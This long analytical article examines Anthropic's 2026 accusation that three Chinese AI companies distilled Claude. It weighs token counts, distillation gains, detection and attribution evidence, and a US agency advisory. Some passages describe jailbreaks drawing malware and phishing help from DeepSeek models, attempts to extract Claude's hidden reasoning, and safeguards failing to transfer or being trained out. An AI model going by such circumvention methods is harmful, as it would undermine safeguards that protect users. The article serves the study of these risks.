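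Lambert writes that obtaining prompts is now often the hardest part of building a training set, especially those that come with carefully designed environments. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, such as a codebase with its tests.

Anthropic did not say whether MiniMax was collecting solutions, tasks or both. MiniMax says it trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 real-world environments and turned most of its staff's work into training environments. Its announcement of the model does not mention Claude as a source of training data. In the announcement, MiniMax says it ran several tests using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but this is not evidence of distillation because developers can connect the tool to their own models.

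### The switch within 24 hours

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

CNAS cites this as evidence that Chinese developers track new American models and adapt to them quickly. But the switch may have taken very little work, because each API request includes the name of a Claude model and an engineer can switch models by changing that name. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it appears. The speed still suggests that MiniMax was following Anthropic's releases and had requests ready that it could send to any model. Anthropic did not say what the other half of the traffic was for, or how long the switch lasted.

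Anthropic named neither model. The MiniMax model was probably M2.5, which came out on 12 February 2026, according to the blogger mlabonne (2026). Anthropic wrote that it had observed the process "through to model launch", so the launch must have happened before its post of 23 February. That rules out the next version, M2.7, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* dates to 18 March. The earlier M2 and M2.1, which MiniMax released after late October 2025, remain possible because Anthropic did not say when the campaign began.

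The Claude model was probably Opus 4.6, which Anthropic unveiled on 5 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases New Model That's Adept at Financial Research* (2026). Anthropic called the new model "our latest system", which fits Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.6 had already replaced Opus 4.5 by the time of the post.

However, MiniMax would have had only a week to collect Claude's answers, filter them, train on them and test the result before M2.5 came out. It might have used the new answers in a last round of fine-tuning, or saved them for M2.7. Opus 4.5 would fit a normal training schedule better. It came out on 24 November 2025, according to the comparison table in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which would have given MiniMax eleven weeks.

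MiniMax's own announcement provides some support for Opus 4.6. It reports that M2.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified in two programming frameworks, solving 79.7 percent of the problems against 78.9 percent in the first, and 76.1 percent against 75.9 percent in the second. MiniMax presents these as its own tests, so it had apparently been running Opus 4.6 within a week of the model's release, although Anthropic's rules barred it from using Claude.

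Testing a rival's model produces traffic, though it isn't distillation. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems. If each problem took 50 exchanges, running the benchmark once in each of the two frameworks would take 50,000 exchanges with the new model. Benchmark tests may therefore account for part of the switch.

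## What a rival model gains from such exchanges

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that the three companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and used this claim to defend export controls. The claim covers American models in general, but the exchange counts cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected and traced. The counts give a minimum for how much text the companies collected, but a company can collect a lot of text and gain little from it.

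### How much text Claude supplied

Developers measure training text in tokens, and Anthropic gave no token counts. In an analysis for Interconnects on the day of the accusation, Nathan Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Many exchanges could be far shorter, since a brief question and a one-page answer total about 1,000 tokens. The table uses 1,000 tokens per exchange as the low assumption and Lambert's 25,000 as the high one.

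| Company | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 325 billion |
| All three | 16.55 million | 17 billion | 414 billion |

Both assumptions can be true of the same piece of work. In a programming job of 50 exchanges, each request repeats the whole conversation so far. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens of new text, the first contains 1,000 tokens and the last contains 50,000. Claude handles almost 1.3 million tokens in all, or about 25,500 per exchange, but most of that is repetition. The finished record that a developer would save for training is only 50,000 tokens long, or 1,000 per exchange. The amount of new text in MiniMax's coding jobs was therefore probably much nearer the low figure. However, a long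 piece of written-out reasoning could put 10,000 new tokens into one exchange.

Even MiniMax's low figure, 13 billion tokens, is large by the standards of published distillation work. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MiniMax's total would be more than three times that. Lambert's colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. MiniMax would have had about two-thirds as many tokens as Olmo 3's set on the low assumption and 16 times as many on the high one.

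If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long as the R1 examples, they would come to 0.75 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used to distil R1. The high figure in the table is unlikely for DeepSeek, because in some requests it asked Claude only for grades.

All of these amounts are small compared with pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. On the high assumption, the exchanges of all three companies together come to less than 3 percent of the tokens used in either run. Moonshot's exchanges come to between 0.02 and 0.55 percent of K2's pre-training tokens.

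The exchanges could affect a model more than these percentages suggest. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge, but a much smaller second phase, post-training, shapes how it works through a problem or uses a tool. A developer would normally use Claude's answers in post-training or the last part of pre-training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens are a lot. Lambert wrote that the amount Moonshot and MiniMax had collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

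### What students learn from a teacher's answers

The R1 project is a useful test of what such data can do, because DeepSeek used the same teacher and the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists the results on three tests: AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American secondary-school students; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

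| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, the largest student model came within eight points of its teacher, while the smallest got little more than a third of the teacher's score. A company therefore needs a capable model of its own before a teacher's answers can help it much. Moonshot had such a model, the trillion-parameter K2.

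Epoch AI also estimated how much pre-training the student models would have needed to reach the same scores without a teacher. The estimate was several times as much computing for GPQA Diamond and at least a hundred times as much for MATH. Epoch AI warns against relying on either figure.

DeepSeek also had advantages over a covert distiller of Claude because it owned the teacher model, R1. It could save R1's complete reasoning and discard bad examples without worrying about bans. A company that failed to extract Claude's hidden reasoning would have had only Claude's answers and after-the-fact explanations.

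The gains look smaller over a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. But distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's small models, which OpenAI distilled from its large ones. Human judges preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56 percent of the time, although the small models do noticeably worse at recalling facts.

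Epoch AI guesses from this "patchy" evidence that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs to reach a given level of general ability by a factor of several, but doubts that the factor is as high as ten. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. On those figures, distillation would help MiniMax a good deal but wouldn't make up for its lack of chips. The reduction can be larger for a developer that cares about one narrow skill, and MiniMax's requests were almost all about programming.

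None of these comparisons trains identical students on small and large sets of Claude's answers, which would directly test how the gain from 150,000 exchanges compares with the gain from 13 million. Academic tests of distillation can also be simpler than what a company would do. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, assumes a "naive attacker" who asks each question once and trains on every reply unchanged. A company with an experienced post-training team would compare several replies and remove the bad ones.

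The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In his February analysis, Lambert wrote that researchers had seen many cases of a particular teacher's outputs making the student worse. In a later post, he reported that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open project that publishes reasoning data, had found it very hard to update their recipes with the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, unexpected model often worked better. An open-weight model on the developer's own servers might therefore do much of what Claude did, without the fake accounts.

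Lambert did expect Claude to be useful where it was clearly ahead. In February he thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work, which was what Moonshot and MiniMax had asked Claude for. He expected that advantage to shrink within a few months.

### Where copying stops helping

According to a later summary by Interconnects, Moonshot post-trained Kimi K2.5 in two main stages, supervised fine-tuning on text and then reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks. Moonshot could have used Claude's answers directly as fine-tuning data, but the reinforcement learning would still have required Kimi K2.5 to make its own attempts at the tasks.

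A student model makes mistakes its teacher would not. Training on Claude's programming records teaches it what to do after each of Claude's moves. Working alone, it may delete the wrong line and end up with a broken file unlike anything in those records. Reinforcement learning lets it try to recover and raises the chance that it will repeat whatever worked. The student has to make these attempts itself, because if Claude made them, the student would only be copying again.

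This practice takes a lot of computing. With 100,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, the student must generate 16 billion tokens on its developer's own chips. Lambert says generating these tokens uses most of the computing in reinforcement learning. As developers do more reinforcement learning, he argues, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers accounts for a smaller share of the finished model's ability, so distillation matters less than before. Epoch AI also says that distillation cannot fully explain how these models learned to reason, but it cites Lambert for the point, so it does not independently confirm his view.

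A teacher can still help by grading the student's attempts. Lambert thinks the gain is modest, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest ones cost too much to run on every attempt. He was responding to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation now happened during reinforcement learning and was becoming more important. Lambert gave no measurements to support his view of graders, and the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues show that a better grader can make a real difference.

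Grading is cheaper when a developer uses it to choose training examples. The student or another model writes ten solutions to a problem, Claude picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the student on it. The student's training data then contains almost none of Claude's own writing. This method also avoids the stalls that a ban could cause during live training. In September, Anthropic said Zhipu had used Claude this way to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi had used it to judge the quality of answers.

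Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in 2026, may show the limits of imitation. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to TechInformed. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

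The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained on another model's answers to ordinary tasks could look competent but could well fail on the hardest problems, where it has few examples to follow. But a company with fewer chips would probably fall behind on those problems whether or not it had distilled anything.

### Whether the companies' progress depended on it

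Lambert concluded in February that Anthropic's concern was "very fair", but that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 samples were few even for an experiment and would have a negligible effect on its next major model. He guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing, and that Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first because Americans had heard of it.

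Lambert builds open models and uses synthetic data, so he has an interest in how people regard distillation. His estimate of DeepSeek's exchanges follows from Anthropic's count and the usual size of a fine-tuning set, which he puts at around a million prompts, so it does not depend on that interest.

The law scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than the other two companies and still made some of China's most powerful models. He suggests that its use of Claude may have been closer to what Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, said AI companies generally do to each other. MiniMax had the most exchanges, but CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025.

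This comparison is weak evidence. The companies have different amounts of money and computing power, and Anthropic did not say when the DeepSeek and Moonshot campaigns took place. DeepSeek may also have relied on other American models. OpenAI had been accusing it of this for a year, and Anthropic would not have seen that traffic.

The companies' lag behind the American leaders has not changed much. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article calling for sanctions on all three, gives an average lag of about seven months since 2023. CAISI estimated roughly eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026. If distillation were letting Chinese companies catch up quickly, the lag should have shrunk, though distillation may have kept it from growing while American companies bought far more chips. The Just Security article concedes that the gain from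 any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

The companies may also have been interested in Claude because they lacked good training data. The technology blog Interconnected argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax shared this problem as independent companies, and that it explains why Anthropic named them and not other Chinese developers. This explanation looked less convincing by September than it had in February, because Anthropic had by then accused Alibaba, which is not short of data, of a campaign nine times the size of the original three combined.

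#### The American agencies' view

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI took a much stronger position than Lambert, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But those show how much the companies wanted the data, and they could have been wrong about its value.

The advisory lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but none of the three existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updates that DeepSeek later issued under both names. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period of "late 2024 and mid-2025" that the agencies give for this activity.

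The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. In its own report that month, Anthropic mentioned only one attempt to distil Fable, by Zhipu. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources, but their claim goes beyond what Anthropic said publicly.

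#### Anthropic's own experiments

In the same September report, Anthropic in effect answered the sceptics by saying its own research had found that distillation could deliver "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. If so, the number of exchanges reported in February could be enough to improve a rival's model, at least for MiniMax and Moonshot.

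The report does not name the student model, give its scores before and after training, or state how many exchanges the researchers used. The number of exchanges matters a great deal because the campaigns in the report range from about 400,000 to 151 million. An experiment with 10 million would be smaller than most of them and would not show what DeepSeek could gain from its original 150,000. Anthropic does not appear to have published the underlying experiments, so outsiders cannot check whether the student was a weak model with a lot of room to improve or one as good as Kimi.

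Anthropic is well placed to do this research. It knows what the companies asked, and it can train student models on as many of Claude's answers as it likes, with or without the hidden reasoning, and compare them. Publishing a graph of the students' scores against the number of exchanges would settle much of the disagreement with Lambert.

For now, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough of Claude's output to improve their models' programming and agentic skills, and probably did improve them if they used it well. The exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were too few to explain DeepSeek's progress. Anthropic later attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but these came five months after the claim, so they cannot explain the advances the claim was about.

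### Why a student may not learn to refuse

Anthropic's other main argument is that distilled models are dangerous. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. In September it dropped the qualification and wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published that October, says that distilled models have "in practice" come out without proportionally robust safeguards. This wording describes the models companies have released and leaves open whether distillation caused their weaker safeguards.

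Some of Claude's protections cannot pass to a model trained on its answers, because they are outside Claude itself. Anthropic runs separate programs that screen requests and replies, and it bans accounts.

Claude's own refusals are different because they are text, which a student model could learn to imitate. But a distiller's data would contain very few of them. A quarter of a million programming jobs include hardly any requests for help with a weapon. A developer would also have good reason to remove the refusals that did occur. If Claude answered 9,800 of 10,000 chemistry questions and declined 200, the developer would probably treat the 200 as failed requests and train only on the rest, which would leave the student with no examples of declining.

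This kind of training can also weaken refusals the student model learned earlier, because every example makes the model more likely to answer. Just Security's article says academic and industry research suggests that distillation can erode safety training in this way.

VentureBeat reported on an Anthropic study of "subliminal learning", in which student models sometimes picked up hidden, unintended traits from their teacher models during distillation, some of them harmful. But the effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different underlying models, so the study gives little reason to expect Claude's caution to reach Kimi or DeepSeek.

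Anthropic adds that a student model can become more dangerous even when the exchanges have little to do with biology or hacking, because better general reasoning helps with everything. It again cites its own research but gives no figures. The closest published support is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which found that training an open model on harmless-looking answers from a leading model could raise its ability in a dangerous field, though not to the leading model's level.

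### What government tests found

In 2025, CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

The DeepSeek and American models differed most in safety when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek models then gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden uses in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

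The comparison is not quite even. TechRepublic says that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. That was possible for the open-weight DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. Part of the gap may therefore come from protections in the American companies' services that a downloaded model lacks. But a gap of more than 80 points is too large to attribute to those protections without further evidence. Anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model also gets it in the form that CAISI tested.

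The clearest finding for Moonshot comes from CAISI and its British counterpart, which reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations during their tests. There is no American refusal rate to compare this with, because the testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure what those models could do. The public versions have the safeguards on.

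### Distillation or the developer's choice

These results fit Anthropic's prediction that distilled models would be poorly protected, but they would also fit if the companies had distilled nothing and had simply spent little on safety. The DeepSeek models that CAISI tested were released before Anthropic's accusation, and Anthropic has not said that any of them was distilled from Claude. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train one copy of a model on Claude's answers and another copy on similar material from elsewhere, then compare how often each refused harmful requests.

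The developer's choices probably matter more. Developers teach models to refuse by using examples of harmful requests and suitable replies, and they can do this after distillation as easily as before. A company can also distil programming skill without the refusals, or ask for the refusals too. DeepSeek apparently did something close to this with politically sensitive questions. It could have used the same accounts to collect Claude's refusals to help with malware if it had wanted them.

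CAISI's evaluation supports this, as it reported both censorship and poor security in the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek had therefore put work into controlling what its models said about politics, as Chinese rules require, and much less into making them resist jailbreaks. Releasing a model's weights does not force a developer to neglect safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, and it complied with at most 12 percent of the harmful requests, if TechRepublic's range for the American models includes it.

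Open weights limit how long any safeguard lasts, because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out of it. This would be true even if the developer had never distilled anything, or had distilled Claude and copied all of its refusals.

Distillation can still make the problem worse, because a company gets more capable models sooner while doing no more safety work than before. A teacher's safeguards may slow this. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees judged less well protected. The teacher's refusals had kept dangerous answers out of the training data, even though the student would not have learned to refuse.

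Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether it transfers or removes safeguards. He also wants it to test whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help. If they can, blocking access to Claude would do little to keep those abilities from spreading.

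## How Anthropic detected the campaigns and named the companies

Before accusing anyone, Anthropic had to decide whether a set of requests was distillation (detection) and which organisation sent them (attribution). An investigator can do one without the other. Google detected the campaign against Gemini but named nobody, and proof that a request came from a DeepSeek employee would not show what the employee wanted it for.

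### Why one prompt proves little

Anthropic published a sample data-analyst prompt and acknowledged that such a prompt may look harmless by itself. It said the pattern revealed the campaigns, because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers. On a given day, half of those 100 accounts send a prompt like the example, and so does one in every 100 ordinary accounts. The prompt then comes from 50 distillers' accounts and 999 ordinary ones, so an account that sends it has only about a 5 percent chance of belonging to a distiller.

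Suppose 300 accounts share a payment card and start and stop work at the same moments. If they belonged to unrelated ordinary customers, about three would send the prompt that day, and the chance of 20 or more sending it would be less than one in ten billion. If 200 of them send it, 40,000 times in total, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

This calculation rules out coincidence but not every innocent explanation. A data-analysis app may send Claude the same opening instructions with every customer's question. If a reseller carried that app's traffic, the same instructions would arrive through hundreds of fake accounts without any distillation. An investigator therefore has to look at what follows the instructions. The app's customers would ask about their own sales figures, while a developer building a training set would want questions that cover a skill systematically. Anthropic's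 listed signs of distillation include content that matches what is most valuable for training, heavy volume in a few areas, and very repetitive prompts. But programming is valuable for training and is also one of the main things ordinary customers use Claude for.

Anthropic described the coordination between accounts in most detail for DeepSeek, whose accounts showed synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggested further warning signs, such as a subscription used far more heavily than expected for its price, or a new account that immediately runs at its maximum allowance. These signs work well for finding resold accounts but less well for determining what the customers behind them are doing.

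### False alarms on a busy service

Anthropic also looks for distillation using classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically. One kind checks for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic gave no error rate for the classifiers in February. In October it said its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

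On a large service, even that rate produces many mistakes. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 15,000 of them are distillation, which would be DeepSeek's daily average if its total were spread over ten days. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the distillation and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would flag 13,500 requests correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so about seven of every eight flagged requests would not be distillation.

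Counting flags by account solves much of this problem. An ordinary account with 1,000 requests would collect about one false flag, while a distiller's account with 1,000 requests would collect about 900 flags. A rule that acted only on accounts with more than 50 flags would separate them. But this assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random. A maths teacher who has Claude write out worked solutions every day might set off the classifier every time, so her account would collect more flags and look more suspicious the longer she used Claude.

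### From accounts to companies

Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, "infrastructure indicators" and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions but did not put a number on it.

An IP address identifies the internet connection that a request came from. A proxy service normally hides its customers' addresses, but an engineer who forgets to use it even once may reveal the office's address. Infrastructure indicators could include servers or domain names that several accounts share. Request metadata is information that accompanies a prompt, such as when it was sent or what software sent it. Anthropic did not say which metadata it used.

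Programming tools can reveal information that identifies their users. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code who wrote a text by the account's owner, and it quoted the owner's email address. A fraudulent account would have a false email address, but a tool might still send the name of a folder on the engineer's computer, and people often name folders after themselves or their employer.

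Clues like these identify the sender of some requests. To reach a total in the millions, Anthropic had to connect those requests to others without such clues. Shared payment methods and timing can show that the same party manages several accounts, but that party may be a reseller with many customers. The totals are therefore less certain than the identification of the companies.

#### DeepSeek

Anthropic said it had used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company. If the tracing is correct, it is strong evidence of who was using the accounts, because a link to specific employees is hard to explain by coincidence.

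DeepSeek's grading requests might have been for benchmarking rather than distillation, since developers often use a strong model to grade answers when they compare models. This explanation is less convincing for the requests that had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, because such text is obviously useful as training data but has little use in a benchmark.

The synchronised traffic is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's involvement than it might seem, because a proxy service balances requests between accounts and pays for many accounts with the same cards whoever its customers are. However, DeepSeek's total is small. If Anthropic had simply attributed all of a large reseller's traffic to DeepSeek, it would probably have counted far more than 150,000 exchanges.

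DeepSeek was also the only one of the three companies that another American company had publicly accused of distillation by then. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek, and Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Those observations concern OpenAI's models, but they make the accusation about Claude more believable.

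#### Moonshot

Anthropic said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not say how many people it had matched or on what details. A match on a common Chinese name would mean little, but several matches on unusual usernames, all belonging to managers at one company, would be very hard to dismiss. Somebody could have planted the names to frame Moonshot, but they would have had to pay for millions of exchanges.

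A more plausible alternative is that Moonshot's staff were using Claude to write software. A programmer working with a coding agent can generate 500 exchanges in a day, since every step is a separate request. At that rate, 100 programmers would reach 3.4 million exchanges in 68 working days. Anthropic found hundreds of accounts of various types, roughly what one would expect if employees had each found their own way to get access to Claude.

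Ordinary programming would not explain everything Anthropic reported, particularly the later attempts to extract Claude's reasoning traces, which an engineer who only wants working code doesn't need. Those attempts are the best evidence that Moonshot was distilling Claude, but their share of the 3.4 million exchanges is unknown, and the rest could be a mixture of distillation and everyday work.

#### MiniMax

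Anthropic attributed by far the most exchanges to MiniMax but gave the least specific evidence for naming it. Anthropic said it relied on request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and checked the timing of the campaign against MiniMax's public product roadmap. It did not mention tracing any accounts to employees.

The timing is weak evidence because MiniMax released models so often. It released four versions of M2 between late October 2025 and mid-March 2026, about one every seven weeks. A burst of traffic ending on a random day in that period would have had about a 30 percent chance of ending in the two weeks before a release. The evidence would be stronger if the traffic had matched several releases or an unusual detail of the roadmap, but Anthropic did not describe the match.

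Everyday programming is also a more plausible alternative explanation for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. The three agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development, including writing, analysing and refining code. Anthropic also described the MiniMax campaign mainly in terms of agentic coding. The agencies add that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax might have done this to get training examples in which the assistant calls itself MiniMax, or only to disguise the tool.

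Anthropic later alleged that MiniMax secretly owned a reseller, but did not say when the reseller began operating. If it was already operating during the campaign, investigators could have traced requests from unrelated customers to MiniMax through the reseller's servers. MiniMax might have saved those customers' conversations for training, as Anthropic suspects, but it would not have written the prompts.

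### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic ended its February post by saying it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post contains conclusions and descriptions, but very little evidence a reader could check. Anthropic left out the account records, IP addresses, real prompts and dates of the campaigns. It did not name the partners that supported its findings, or say which of the three attributions they supported.

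In its September report, Anthropic listed the domain names, a server address and the app names behind a network of fake dating apps, so that other companies could look for them. It published no such list for the distillation campaigns, possibly because the details would have shown the distillers how it had caught them.

The logs also do not record what happened to Claude's answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the company could not precisely measure how much the Chinese models had improved. "What we can say with confidence is they distilled us at scale," he said. Anthropic could see the companies collecting suitable training data, and inferred that they had trained on it. The inference is reasonable, since few other uses would justify asking for Claude's hidden reasoning.

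Several organisations could check parts of the accusation. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud platforms and the authorities. The cloud platforms that sell Claude have their own records of customers and payments. A court could order Anthropic to produce its logs. The accused companies could also let inspectors examine their training data, though nobody could be sure they had shown all of it.

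An outside auditor could estimate what share of the 16 million exchanges were ordinary customers' questions by reading a random sample. If 100 out of 1,000 were, the true share would probably be between 8 and 12 percent. The auditor could do the same for each company, but no such audit has appeared. Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese AI companies, but that was a judgement about Chinese companies in general.

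### The American agencies' advisory

The three agencies published their advisory on 8 September 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The agencies do not explain where each finding in the advisory came from, so it is unclear how much of it independently confirms Anthropic's claims. Independent findings would be valuable because the agencies can intercept communications and demand company records, which Anthropic cannot. But Anthropic had been passing its indicators to the authorities since February. If the agencies mostly repeated what Anthropic had told them, the advisory would add little beyond showing that they believed it.

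Some differences suggest that the agencies had sources besides Anthropic. They accuse StepFun of distilling several Claude models, but StepFun is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not. The agencies' list of what DeepSeek took includes legal work and creative writing, but leaves out the grading and censorship requests that Anthropic had described. Some of the material may have come from OpenAI, Google or xAI, since the advisory covers their models too. That material would be independent of Anthropic, though it would still come from the American AI industry.

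The agencies also had political reasons to publish. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* said that upcoming talks between American and Chinese officials on AI security probably explained the timing.

#### The dates

The advisory contains errors that make it less reliable as confirmation. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Most of the twelve models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after both releases.

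| Model on the agencies' DeepSeek list | Release | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | None |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Too late for the original R1 and V3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | Too late for the original R1 and V3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Too late for the original R1 and V3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Too late for the original R1 and V3 |
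| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Also late for "mid-2025" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Clearly after "mid-2025" |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear | OpenAI sold no models under these exact names |

Later updates could explain most of these models, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing versions of V3 until December. For Sonnet 4.5, either the agencies' end date is wrong or the model should not be on the list.

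The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that in late 2025 MiniMax distilled models including Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The claim can be true only if "M2" includes later versions such as M2.1 and M2.5.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been an odd one to distill in 2025. It also includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without deceiving anyone.

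None of this shows that the central accusation is false. Somebody may have combined several companies' reports under one date range. But readers cannot check the agencies' sources and have to rely on their care, and a careful editor would have caught these mistakes. The advisory makes it more likely that all three companies used American models without permission, but it does not confirm Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts.

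### Looking for Claude in the finished models

Researchers can also look for traces of the teacher model in the student model, which does not require Anthropic's logs. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek make this easier by releasing their models' weights.

#### Models that give the wrong name

Users sometimes notice a Chinese model introducing itself as Claude. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested how often 16 models misidentified themselves. It hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up with more direct questions if a model evaded it. MiniMax's M2.5 directly gave a wrong identity in 82 percent of conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in 61 percent. Anthropic's February accusation most plausibly concerned these two models.

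However, the rate includes any wrong identity, not just Claude, and the questions were designed to confuse the models. An earlier study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), found that models hardly ever misidentified themselves outright.

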